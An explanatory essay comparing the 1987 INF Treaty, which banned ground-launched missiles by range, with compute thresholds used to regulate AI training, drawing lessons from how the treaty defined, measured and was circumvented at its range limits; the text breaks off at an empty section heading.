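# Compute thresholds for AI and the missile treaty that regulated by range

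## The missile treaty, the compute threshold and the question that links them

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty did not cover shorter-range missiles. A compute threshold, a much newer legal device, is an amount of computation above which a developer who trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties or, under some proposals, may not train the model at all. Both rules use a number to identify a class of worrying technology, with missiles measured by distance and AI models by a count of arithmetic steps.

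### The treaty, from the SS-20 to the withdrawal of 2019

In early 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy a new ballistic missile, the SS-20. Its predecessors, the SS-4 and SS-5, carried one warhead each. The SS-20 carried three, and each could hit a separate target up to 5,000 km away. The missile was mobile, so its crews could hide it and move it quickly. From the eastern Soviet Union it could reach most of Asia, according to the U.S. Department of State's archived history, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

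The alliance's complaint was partly about range from the start. By then the Soviet Union had matched the United States in intercontinental weapons, and Western Europe had no land-based missiles with a range comparable to the SS-20's. In the communiqué of its ministers' meeting in Brussels on 12 December, NATO (1979) said this left a gap in the alliance's options for a nuclear response and cast doubt on its whole strategy of deterrence. The ministers decided to station American missiles in Europe and, at the same time, to offer Moscow negotiations on limits for both sides. The deployment would consist of 108 launchers for the Pershing II, a ballistic missile, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small pilotless aircraft.

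Those negotiations took six years and nearly failed. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to give up the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Moscow proposed limiting each side to 300 missiles and aircraft, counting British and French forces in the Western total. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, and formal talks resumed only in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two sides were still discussing letting each keep 100 warheads. In July 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted a worldwide ban.

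By then the ban covered missiles with ranges as short as 500 km, well below the range of the SS-20 or the Pershing II, the missiles that had started the dispute. American negotiators had pressed since 1985 for restraints on shorter-range missiles because, as the U.S. Department of State explains, these could cover the same targets as the longer-range ones. In other words, the negotiators expected that if the minimum range were set too high, missiles just below it could replace the banned ones.

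Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Each country had three years to eliminate its missiles with ranges above 1,000 km and 18 months to eliminate those between 500 and 1,000 km, together with launchers and support equipment. Neither could have such missiles again. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *INF Treaty*, the ban also covered production and flight-testing, and it applied to missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads.

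The treaty required both countries to destroy the missiles but let them rework the warheads for weapons it did not cover, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) points out. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, a tally from the time of the signing, put the number of warheads on the missiles to be destroyed at 1,939.

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 11 May 1991, when the Soviet Union eliminated its last declared SS-20. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones, so the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many. The treaty was the first nuclear agreement between the two countries to reduce their existing weapons, since earlier ones had set ceilings.

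The treaty had no expiry date, but either side could leave on six months' notice. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. It left because, it said, Russia had deployed a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty. After the withdrawal, Russia observed a self-imposed moratorium on deploying missiles in the banned range until August 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025).

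### What training is, and why lawmakers count it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, connected in a pattern called the architecture. Training means repeatedly running examples through the model and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. A language model, for instance, predicts the next piece of a text, and its errors determine how the parameters are adjusted. Most training happens in one long run, known as pre-training, on a vast and varied body of data. Developers then usually train the model further in shorter rounds, known as fine-tuning, to refine particular skills or habits. When people use the finished model, it produces answers without changing its parameters, a kind of computation called inference.

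All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers in a format called floating point. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance would then be the car's speed.

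Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach that threshold in a week, or about a thousand to reach it in a year, and more in practice because chips seldom run at their peak speed. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

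Regulators worry about what an AI model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and about the harm that could follow. Compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what regulators care about. The justification comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have observed across many models. As developers use more compute, along with more data and more parameters, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these three correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

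Training compute is still a useful measure, largely because of timing. A developer can estimate it before the training run begins, from the planned architecture and the amount of data, whereas a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, requires a model. Developers have good reason to make that estimate anyway, because a large run ties up thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A regulator can therefore require, for example, protection against theft of the model while training is still under way.

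The other attraction of a high threshold is that few models reach it. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chip time at roughly $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, on optimistic 2024 rental prices and without staff or preliminary experiments. Most universities and small companies cannot spend that much, so a high threshold spares them the paperwork without anyone having to write an exemption. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, could identify only 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, from a dozen developers, in a database of more than 3,700. Many of the figures are estimates, some of them no more than educated guesses, and another 22 models were too close to the line to rule out, but an inspector would still have few models to check.

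The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and spending on it keeps rising. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with wide margins of error. A regulator must either supervise a growing number of models or raise the threshold, which requires confidence that the models it releases from supervision are harmless.

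### The same three steps, with different consequences

Heim and Koessler break the design of a rule for AI models into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. The precedents they mention come from domestic regulation, such as American contaminant limits that trigger a fuller ecological study, or the EU's special duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. But the scheme also fits the INF Treaty fairly well. The risk was a nuclear attack on Europe or Asia by missiles such as the SS-20. The metric was range, the thresholds were 500 and 5,500 km, and the requirement was to destroy the missiles the treaty covered.

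Once lawmakers or negotiators have decided which danger to regulate, they make both kinds of rule in the same three steps. They choose a parameter they can measure, set a threshold on it, and attach consequences to one side of the threshold. This parallel is an inference from comparing the missile treaty with the writing on compute thresholds. Its usefulness depends on how closely the two kinds of rule resemble each other, and the resemblance weakens at the third step.

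The INF Treaty abolished the class of missiles it defined, whereas most AI rules require developers of the models they define to notify an authority, test the model, report serious incidents and guard against theft. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposed schemes with an upper limit beyond which nobody could develop or deploy a model, apart from a few exempt projects. These schemes are much closer to the treaty. Neither the EU's law nor the revoked American order set such a limit.

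This matters because a crude parameter does less damage in a mild rule. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirements based on it should be. They would use compute only as a first filter and base serious decisions on a closer examination of each model. If a model above the line turns out to be harmless, the authorities can lift the precautions. The treaty had no comparable second stage, and a missile in the banned band had to be eliminated whatever its owner meant to do with it. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, a rule with such a final consequence needs a very good parameter.

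When a compute threshold serves as a filter, closer examination can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but it will not find a dangerous one below it, because only models above the threshold are examined. A compute rule that merely imposes duties shares this weakness with an outright ban.

The comparison depends on two questions. The first is whether the parameter separates things that have the dangerous property from things that lack it. Range has an advantage here because it describes what a finished missile can do and directly determines which cities the missile can threaten from a given place. Training compute describes what went into a model, much as hours of factory labour describe what went into a missile. A kilometre also meant the same in 2019 as in 1987, whereas developers keep improving their algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute.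 But range alone did not determine which missiles were regulated. The treaty applied only to missiles launched from the ground, so a missile with the same range was legal on a ship or an aircraft.

The other question is whether the danger moves to the unregulated side. That side is unregulated only in a relative sense, since a model below a compute threshold is still subject to ordinary law, such as copyright and liability, much as a missile outside the INF Treaty might fall under some other agreement. The American negotiators of 1985 had this shift in mind when they asked for restraints on shorter-range missiles. AI developers also have possible substitutes for training above the threshold, including small specialised models, more computation at the time of use, and distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The missile treaty provides three decades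 of conduct to examine, but compute thresholds entered law only in October 2023, so much of the answer for AI has to come from how developers build and improve their models.

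## How the treaty measured range and classified missiles

The distance a missile flies depends on the weight of its warhead, the path it follows and how much of its fuel it burns, so the drafters of the INF Treaty had to choose which distance would count. They called this legal figure the missile's "range capability". The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* gives the full text, which defines the missile classes in Article II, names the existing missiles in Article III, bans production and testing in Article VI and gives the measuring rules in Article VII.

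### Two classes and a list of names

Article II defines a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic trajectory for most of its flight. Its engine burns for the first few minutes at most, and then it coasts like a thrown stone. A cruise missile propels itself and stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The treaty covered a missile of either kind only if it was ground-launched and served to deliver a weapon. Article VII exempts interceptors, which are missiles developed and tested solely to hit objects in the air or in space.

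Article II classifies a missile in the banned band as intermediate-range if its range capability is above 1,000 km, and as shorter-range if it is 1,000 km or less. The band included its end points, so the treaty banned a missile with a range capability of exactly 500 km but not one with 499 km. The 1,000 km boundary mattered much less, since it mainly determined the deadline for destroying a missile and where its owner could keep it until then.

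Article VI banned flight-testing and the production of missiles, stages and launchers, but not research. Pifer (2018), a former American ambassador to Ukraine, notes that a government could do research and development on a banned missile as long as it did not flight-test it.

The same article made an exception that let each country produce one type of unrestricted ballistic missile with a stage outwardly similar to a stage of a banned intermediate-range missile, provided that the two stages were not interchangeable. The exception applied to the Soviet SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a stage like one of the SS-20's. Missiles on opposite sides of the upper range limit could therefore look similar enough for an inspector to confuse them from the outside. The similarity between the SS-25 and the SS-20 was among the last issues in the negotiations, according to the U.S. Arms Control and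 Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988).

Article III classifies existing missiles by name, without measuring their range. The intermediate-range types were the American Pershing II and the BGM-109G cruise missile, and the Soviet SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. The shorter-range types were the American Pershing IA and the Soviet SS-12 and SS-23. The measuring rules in Article VII apply only to missiles not on this list.

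The list spared the two governments some arguments about range. Official American publications give different ranges even for the SS-20, the missile at the centre of the dispute. The State Department gives 5,000 km, while the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives 4,000 km. The difference had no legal effect because the treaty listed the SS-20 by name.

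### Tested distance and possible distance

Paragraph 4 of Article VII defines the range capability of missiles not on the list. For a ballistic missile, it is "the maximum range to which it has been tested". For a cruise missile, it is the greatest distance the missile can cover in its "standard design mode", flying until its fuel runs out. That distance is measured along the flight path projected onto the Earth's surface, so climbing and descending don't add to it.

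The rules differ because ballistic and cruise missiles fly differently. A ballistic missile follows a predictable trajectory, so an observer can measure its range fairly easily by tracking a test. A cruise missile can change direction and land well before its fuel runs out. The Congressional Research Service explains that one observed flight is unlikely to reveal how far a cruise missile could go. An analyst also needs to estimate its fuel and weight, and the range still varies with altitude and route.

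If the negotiators had also used the tested distance for cruise missiles, an owner could have kept almost any cruise missile legal by ending every test at 499 km. The owner of a ballistic missile can also shorten its test flights, by burning only part of the fuel or by sending the missile on an unusually high or flat path. The negotiators accepted that weakness for ballistic missiles, presumably because both governments can observe a tested distance without having to calculate it.

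Suppose a country builds a new ground-launched missile, tests it to 480 km and gives it enough fuel for 700 km. If the missile is ballistic, the unused fuel does not count. Its range capability is 480 km, so the treaty does not limit it. If the country later flies one to 510 km, the range capability becomes 510 km and the missile is a banned shorter-range missile.

If the same missile is a cruise missile, its range capability is 700 km from the start, and the treaty bans it even though it has never flown farther than 480 km. The owner's best defence would be to dispute the calculation, for example by arguing that the 700 km figure assumes a higher and more economical flight than the missile's "standard design mode". Article II, which contains the treaty's definitions, does not define "standard design mode".

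Under Article VII, if one missile was classified as intermediate-range or shorter-range, so was every other missile of its type. In the ballistic example, the single flight to 510 km would have led to a ban on the whole stock, including missiles already deployed. The owner could not have exempted some of them by loading less fuel or changing their guidance. Similarly, if a launcher had ever contained or fired a banned missile, all launchers of its type were banned.

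This made the other side's task much easier, because it had to detect only one flight instead of examining every missile. It also ruled out the kind of conversion that the US Defense Department proposed in 1987, after NATO had come out in favour of eliminating shorter-range missiles as well. The plan was to turn Pershing IIs into shorter-range Pershing IBs and give them to West Germany. This dismayed the Soviet side, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Article X of the final treaty lists the Pershing IB among the missiles that the two countries had tested but never deployed and had to eliminate within six months.

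The rule depends, however, on knowing whether two missiles are of the same type, and Article II does not define "type" either.

### Range without payload

A ballistic missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and a little arithmetic shows how much farther. The speed a rocket reaches when its fuel is gone is approximately

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass of the loaded rocket at launch, m₁ the mass left after the fuel has burned, and ln the natural logarithm. The warhead is part of both masses. Over short distances, and ignoring the air, the curvature of the Earth and the pull of gravity during the burn, the greatest range is about v²/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s².

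An imaginary missile has 3,000 kg of fuel, 1,100 kg of structure and an exhaust speed of 2,300 m/s. With a 900 kg warhead, it weighs 5,000 kg at launch and 2,000 kg after the burn, reaches about 2,110 m/s and flies about 450 km. With a 450 kg warhead, it weighs 4,550 kg at launch and 1,550 kg after the burn, reaches about 2,480 m/s and flies about 625 km. Real missiles lose some speed and range to drag and gravity, but a lighter warhead still makes them fly farther. Halving the warhead's weight takes this missile past the 500 km line and into the banned range, with no change to the engine or the fuel.

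The INF Treaty's definition of range capability does not mention payload. If the owner of the imaginary missile tested it only with the heavy warhead, its range capability would stay at 450 km, even though the owner could switch to the light warhead in a war. Conversely, the full distance flown in a single test with an unusually light load would count as the missile's range capability.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries that began in the same year as the treaty, uses both payload and range in its main threshold. Its members apply their strictest controls to complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. They also account for the trade-off between the two figures, so an exporter cannot avoid the controls by advertising a missile with a heavy load and a short range. The imaginary missile would exceed this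 threshold with either warhead. This definition is more complete, but it requires officials to work out what a missile could do from its design. An exporting government has that design when a company applies for a licence. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union could observe each other's missile flights but could not expect to see the blueprints of each other's next missile.

### The Oka, which the treaty banned by name

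The SS-23, known in the Soviet Union as the Oka, was a modern, highly mobile ballistic missile. The Soviet side put its range at 400 km. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that, in the Soviet view, the Oka had never flown 500 km in a test and was on the treaty's list only because the United States insisted. It would have been legal under the rule for new ballistic missiles, but because Article III listed it, its range did not matter.

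The Oka, or SS-23, marked the lower limit of the proposed class before that limit was set in kilometres. In October 1986, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American negotiators proposed limits on missiles with a range at least equal to the SS-23's and no greater than the SS-12's. This definition included the SS-23 whatever its range was. Secretary of State George Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include the missile when they met in Moscow on 14 April 1987. Two weeks later Soviet negotiators presented a proposal on shorter-range missiles that set a floor of 500 km but also covered the SS-23, which had a stated range of 400 km.

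Gorbachev had political reasons to give way. In July he told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, that including the missile would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing IB. The National Security Archive judges that the concession helped to unblock the negotiations. But the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of the missiles, and its military heavily criticised the decision.

*Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024) recounts how the disagreement about range came back after the signing. In May 1989 Gorbachev complained to the new secretary of state, James Baker, that the United States was still planning to put a successor to its Lance missile in Europe, with a range of 450 km, more than Moscow's figure for the Oka (SS-23). Baker asked Rozanne Ridgway, a diplomat who had taken part in the talks about the Oka, to explain. She said that the SS-23 had a range of more than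 500 km, that the United States had agreed not to have a system of that range, and that this did not apply to the Lance successor.

Each side's position depended on the range it assigned to the Oka. If the missile flew 400 km, the Soviet Union had given up a weapon below the treaty's 500 km limit and could expect some restraint below that range in return. Moscow had only done what the treaty required of everyone if the Oka flew more than 500 km. Two days after the meeting, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly threatened to suspend the destruction of the missiles if NATO modernised its nuclear weapons in Europe.

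Some Russian experts still believe that Moscow traded the Oka for the Lance successor. Chekov doubts this, because Washington dropped the Lance successor only in May 1990, after the Berlin Wall and the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, and would probably have dropped it even without a trade.

It is unclear from the published figures how far the Oka could have flown. A footnote to *Five Years without the INF Treaty* gives a declared maximum of 400 km but adds that upgrades could have increased it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives 310 miles (499 km), which looks like a rounded conversion of 500 km. The American claim may have been based on how far the missile could fly with a lighter warhead or other changes, and the Soviet claim on how far it had actually flown, so they could both have been true. Because the treaty listed the missile by name, the Soviet Union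 had a clear obligation, which it carried out, and the two governments never had to agree on the missile's range.

### The 9M729 and the flight of 480 km

The United States left the treaty over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. The missile appeared long after the treaty was signed in 1987, so its status under the treaty depended on the rules for measuring range.

American agencies noticed the first suspicious tests in 2008, but the government did not accuse Russia of a violation until July 2014. Article VII partly explains the delay. A cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft did not count as ground-launched if its owner tested it at a test site, from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and was distinguishable from operational launchers. A long flight from such a launcher could therefore have been a legal test of a naval missile. Rose Gottemoeller,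 then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that American officials had recognised the missile as ground-launched only later in the series of tests.

Daniel Coats, the U.S. Director of National Intelligence, described the evidence in November 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of his statement, Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each set of flights looked permissible by itself, but Coats said that together they gave Russia a missile of banned range on a mobile ground launcher.

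In response, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that the 9M729 was an improved version of a missile for the Iskander-M, a mobile launcher system whose ballistic missiles had flown less than 500 km in tests. He said that Russia had launched the 9M729 to its maximum range on 18 September 2017, and that it had flown less than 480 km.

That would have been a complete defence for a ballistic missile that had never flown farther. For a cruise missile, the 480 km figure is only as reliable as the claim that it was the maximum, because the treaty defined range as the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel. To check the claim, an outsider would have to know how much fuel the missile carried, how fast it burned the fuel and what flight profile was standard.

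Pifer suggested in January 2018 that the Russian military exhibit the 9M729 and explain its characteristics. A year later in Geneva, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, if the United States demonstrated that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection would not confirm how far the missile could travel, and she demanded its verifiable destruction.

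Russia went ahead with a display on 23 January 2019, showing the missile's closed canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. No American or NATO officials came. Seeing the closed canister could hardly have settled a question about the missile's fuel. Russian officers conceded that the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older cruise missile, the 9M728, but said that the extra length held a larger warhead and guidance equipment and added no range.

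The American case was stronger than the Russian one in that it included flights of well over 500 km, which showed that the missile used could travel that far. It also persuaded the NATO allies, whose foreign ministers declared Russia in material breach in December 2018. But the conclusion depended on the same missile having made both sets of flights, and American officials published neither the exact distances nor the data they had used to identify the missile. They gave Russia more detail, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Russia never accepted the finding, and the two governments still disagreed about the missile's range when the treaty ended in August 2019.

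### The RS-26 and the upper limit

At the 5,500 km limit, by contrast, a ballistic missile's owner had a reason to show that it could fly farther. A missile that exceeded this distance in a test counted as strategic, so it fell outside the INF Treaty and under the separate agreements on intercontinental weapons.

American senators noticed a loophole in 1988, while they were deciding whether to approve the treaty. They asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile much like the SS-20, fly it once beyond 5,500 km, and then test and use it at shorter distances. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, confirmed that it could. A single flight beyond the limit was enough to put a missile outside the treaty, however many shorter flights followed.

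The State Department later qualified this in a letter to the Senate. Its officials argued that a missile could still count as a new intermediate-range type if its long flight had used a different configuration of stages or warheads from its later, shorter flights. On this reading, a country could not fly a missile to intercontinental distance with one light warhead and then deploy it with several heavy ones for targets in Europe. The definition of range capability ignored payload, and the officials tried to account for payload through the definition of a type. They did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed. They also confirmed that the treaty would not limit a missile that flew both intercontinental and intermediate distances in the same configuration.

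Russia's RS-26 came close to the case that the senators had imagined. The Congressional Research Service lists four flight tests:

| Date | Route | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Plesetsk to Kura | about 5,800 km | failed |
| May 2012 | Plesetsk to Kura | about 5,800 km | succeeded |
| October 2012 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,050 km | succeeded |
| June 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,050 km | succeeded |

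The RS-26's legal status therefore depended on one successful flight, which exceeded the limit by about 300 km. Russian officials consistently called it an intercontinental missile, which was correct under Glitman's reading of the treaty.

Critics suspected that Russia had designed the missile for targets at intermediate range and had made the long flight only to meet the treaty's legal requirements. Their best evidence was that the missile reportedly carried a single warhead in the first three tests and a "new combat payload", perhaps several warheads, in the last. But the third test covered only 2,050 km with a single warhead, so a heavier load cannot explain both short flights. The route also had an innocent explanation. Russia tests its missile-defence radars at Sary-Shagan and had sent older intercontinental missiles there to study ways of getting past such defences.

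The United States never charged Russia with a violation over the RS-26. In its 2018 compliance report, the State Department called it an intercontinental missile and distinguished it from the offending cruise missile. That was still the US position when the treaty lapsed. In November 2024 Russia fired a missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon described it as an intermediate-range missile based on the RS-26. A later derivative proves little about what Russia intended in 2012, but it suggests the critics were right that such a design could easily be used at intermediate range.

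### How much the number settled

Measuring range in kilometres gave both governments a common unit and a threshold that their engineers could design around. The planned Lance successor, at 450 km, and the Iskander's ballistic missiles both stayed below 500 km. The two governments did not have to decide whether such missiles were "destabilising" or "offensive", terms that diplomats could have argued over for years.

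The treaty named every type of missile that the two countries destroyed. Its measuring rules applied to later designs, and worked best for a ballistic missile whose longest flight both sides had observed. The question with the 9M729 was whether flights from two launchers involved the same missile, and with the RS-26 it was whether a missile with a different payload was still the same type. Neither question could be settled by measuring distance. Using a physical measure left less room for dispute, but much of the remaining disagreement was about which missile was being measured.

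If the treaty's history is a guide to compute thresholds, the unit itself will cause few disputes, because a floating-point operation is as definite as a kilometre. Developers and regulators are more likely to disagree about which operations count toward a model's total and when a modified model becomes a new one.

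## What the treaty left unregulated and what happened there

The INF Treaty left four large gaps. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep tactical missiles, which were launched from the ground and had ranges under 500 km. They could put missiles of any range on ships, submarines and aircraft. Missiles with ranges above 5,500 km were left to separate negotiations on strategic arms. Other countries, above all China, had no obligations under the treaty. The historian Geiger writes in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that the treaty removed only about 3 per cent of the world's nuclear arsenal, so many weapons remained that could replace the banned ones.

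### How the lower limit came to be 500 km

Before the talks began in 1981, officials and journalists usually called the weapons "theatre nuclear forces". America's European allies disliked the phrase because it suggested that a nuclear war could stay in Europe. Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, proposed "intermediate-range" instead, so that a weapon's range, rather than its location, would define the class. His account appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*.

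A class of missiles defined by range needs a lower limit, and for most of the negotiations that limit was 1,000 km. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two sides discussed deep cuts to missiles above that range, but the Soviet Union offered only a freeze on shorter-range missiles.

Many of these were SS-12s, with a range of about 900 km. The Soviet army had stationed some of them in East Germany, where they could reach London and Paris, as the SS-20 could from the Soviet Union. A treaty covering only missiles with ranges above 1,000 km would have abolished the SS-20 but allowed the SS-12, which could hit many of the same targets.

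Because of this danger, the United States had asked in 1985 for limits on shorter-range missiles. Gorbachev went much further in April 1987, when, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, he offered to discuss eliminating them. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the idea in June, Reagan formally proposed it on 15 June, and on 22 July Gorbachev accepted what diplomats called the "double zero", meaning zero missiles in each of the treaty's two classes.

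The reasoning behind the second zero also applies below 500 km, since a tactical missile close enough to the border can hit some of the same targets as a shorter-range one. The negotiators stopped at 500 km largely because several NATO governments wanted to keep some nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had much larger conventional forces, and NATO's plans relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if those forces broke through. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, feared that a "third zero" would follow the first two. She wanted a "firebreak" against it and new missiles in the range the treaty left unregulated.

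### The quarrel over the missiles below the limit

The treaty's lower limit of 500 km was very bad for West Germany, because the tactical missiles and nuclear artillery on both sides of the border between the two German states would have done most of their damage in Germany. Politicians in Chancellor Helmut Kohl's party had a slogan about this: "the shorter the nukes' range, the deadlier for the Germans" (Geiger's translation).

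Manfred Wörner, the defence minister, made the argument at length in a letter to Kohl in April 1987. A double zero, he wrote, would remove NATO's missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory and leave those that could hit only Germany. The allies would then press for more of the latter, and West Germany would face that dispute alone.

On 15 May Kohl's office announced, without consulting the allies or the foreign ministry, that the negotiations should cover all weapons with ranges from zero to 1,000 km. The next day, some newspapers reported that Kohl opposed the zero option, and others that he wanted a total zero. The foreign ministry's disarmament officials thought the announcement was a blunder. It did not separate nuclear weapons from conventional and chemical ones, and even a nuclear-only version could have brought back artillery and aircraft, which Western negotiators had worked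 for years to keep out of the talks. A lower limit of zero would have closed the gap under 500 km, but it would have required counting guns that could fire either conventional or nuclear shells.

Kohl's government accepted the double zero on 1 June. In return it asked for later negotiations on the weapons below 500 km. Reagan promised these, but within days Britain and France tried to weaken the commitment. The dispute continued after the treaty was signed. NATO had 88 Lance systems, American tactical missiles with a range of about 130 km, and the Warsaw Pact had sixteen times as many weapons in that category. Thatcher saw this imbalance as a reason to build a better missile, while the government in Bonn concluded that both sides should negotiate their numbers down.

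NATO's summit in May 1989 put off the decision on replacing the Lance missile until 1992. But on 3 May 1990, six months after the Berlin Wall opened, President George H. W. Bush cancelled the replacement. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its tactical missiles, about 2,000 weapons, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises.

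These withdrawals dealt with most of what the Germans had feared in 1987. They owed little to the treaty's design, since the front line through Germany had disappeared and missiles meant for it no longer had a purpose. The promises were also looser than the treaty, because neither country signed anything or accepted inspections. They covered only nuclear warheads, so both countries could keep building tactical missiles with conventional ones. The results are still hard to check. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019), an article in an American military journal, cites an official estimate that Russia had between 1,000 and 6,000 non-strategic nuclear weapons in 2019, compared with about 500 on the American side.

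### Ships, aircraft and strategic missiles

The Soviet Union had wanted a wider treaty. Its early proposals covered medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe and the waters around it. The Congressional Research Service notes that these would have included American aircraft and sea-launched cruise missiles. The United States insisted on a treaty that covered only ground-launched missiles.

The treaty banned the BGM-109G, a truck-launched version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile, but did not cover Tomahawks launched from ships and submarines. The United States destroyed 443 BGM-109Gs while its navy kept the same basic missile. Nuclear Tomahawks remained at sea until the withdrawals of 1991, and the navy has used conventional ones in several wars since.

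Senators asked in 1988 whether the Soviet Union could still attack Europe after it had destroyed its SS-20s. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, agreed that it could by aiming strategic missiles at European targets, "with some disruption to their programming". Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, testified that intercontinental missiles, submarines and aircraft could carry out the SS-20's missions. NATO also had alternatives. Anderson and Nelson report that American commanders in Europe had never felt short of nuclear weapons, since they had thousands of short-range and air-delivered ones as well as 400 Poseidon missiles on submarines. The new ground-launched missiles of 1983 served mainly to reassure the allies.

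Agreements on strategic arms limited many of the weapons that Carlucci and Kissinger had in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in the 1970s to treat 5,500 km as the point where a missile became strategic, so the strategic rules began at the upper end of the INF Treaty's range. New START, the last of these agreements, expired in February 2026.

No comparable rules applied to conventional cruise missiles at sea. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria, more than 1,500 km away. Putting the same missile on a truck would have been illegal under the treaty, and some analysts suspect that the 9M729 is a Kalibr adapted for truck launch.

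### Missiles designed around the limits

The treaty's influence is easiest to see in weapons that engineers designed to stay just outside its range limits. After the Soviet Union destroyed the SS-23 (Oka), the same design bureau produced the Iskander, whose ballistic missile has an official range of up to 500 km. If Moscow's figure of 400 km for the SS-23 was right, Russia ended up with a legal missile that flew farther than the one it had given up.

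The US Army specified a range of 499 km for the Precision Strike Missile solely because of the treaty. The missile replaces the ATACMS, an older tactical missile that flies about 300 km.

The list below gives some of the missiles that filled the four gaps. The dates refer to first service, first test, first known combat use or first public display.

| Missile | Country | Launched from | Approximate range | Date |
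|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-M | Russia | ground | up to 500 km | in service 2006 |
| Precision Strike Missile | United States | ground | 499 km as first specified | tested 2019 |
| Kalibr | Russia | ships and submarines | over 1,500 km | used 2015 |
| Kinzhal | Russia | aircraft | 2,000 km, by Russia's account | announced 2018 |
| DF-26 | China | ground | 4,000 km | displayed 2015 |

The Kinzhal appears to be an Iskander missile that a fighter jet carries to high altitude and releases at high speed. Russia's figure for its range probably includes part of the jet's flight. Even so, Russia could legally put a missile with a range under 500 km on an aircraft and get a weapon that reached well into the banned range.

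American planners also looked for ways around the ban. According to Russia Matters, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense from 2001 to 2006, explored putting conventional warheads on some submarine-launched nuclear missiles, partly because the United States had no ground-based medium-range missiles. This substitute would have been expensive, and also worrying, because a foreign radar operator who saw such a missile could not have known that its warhead was conventional.

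### The countries that never signed

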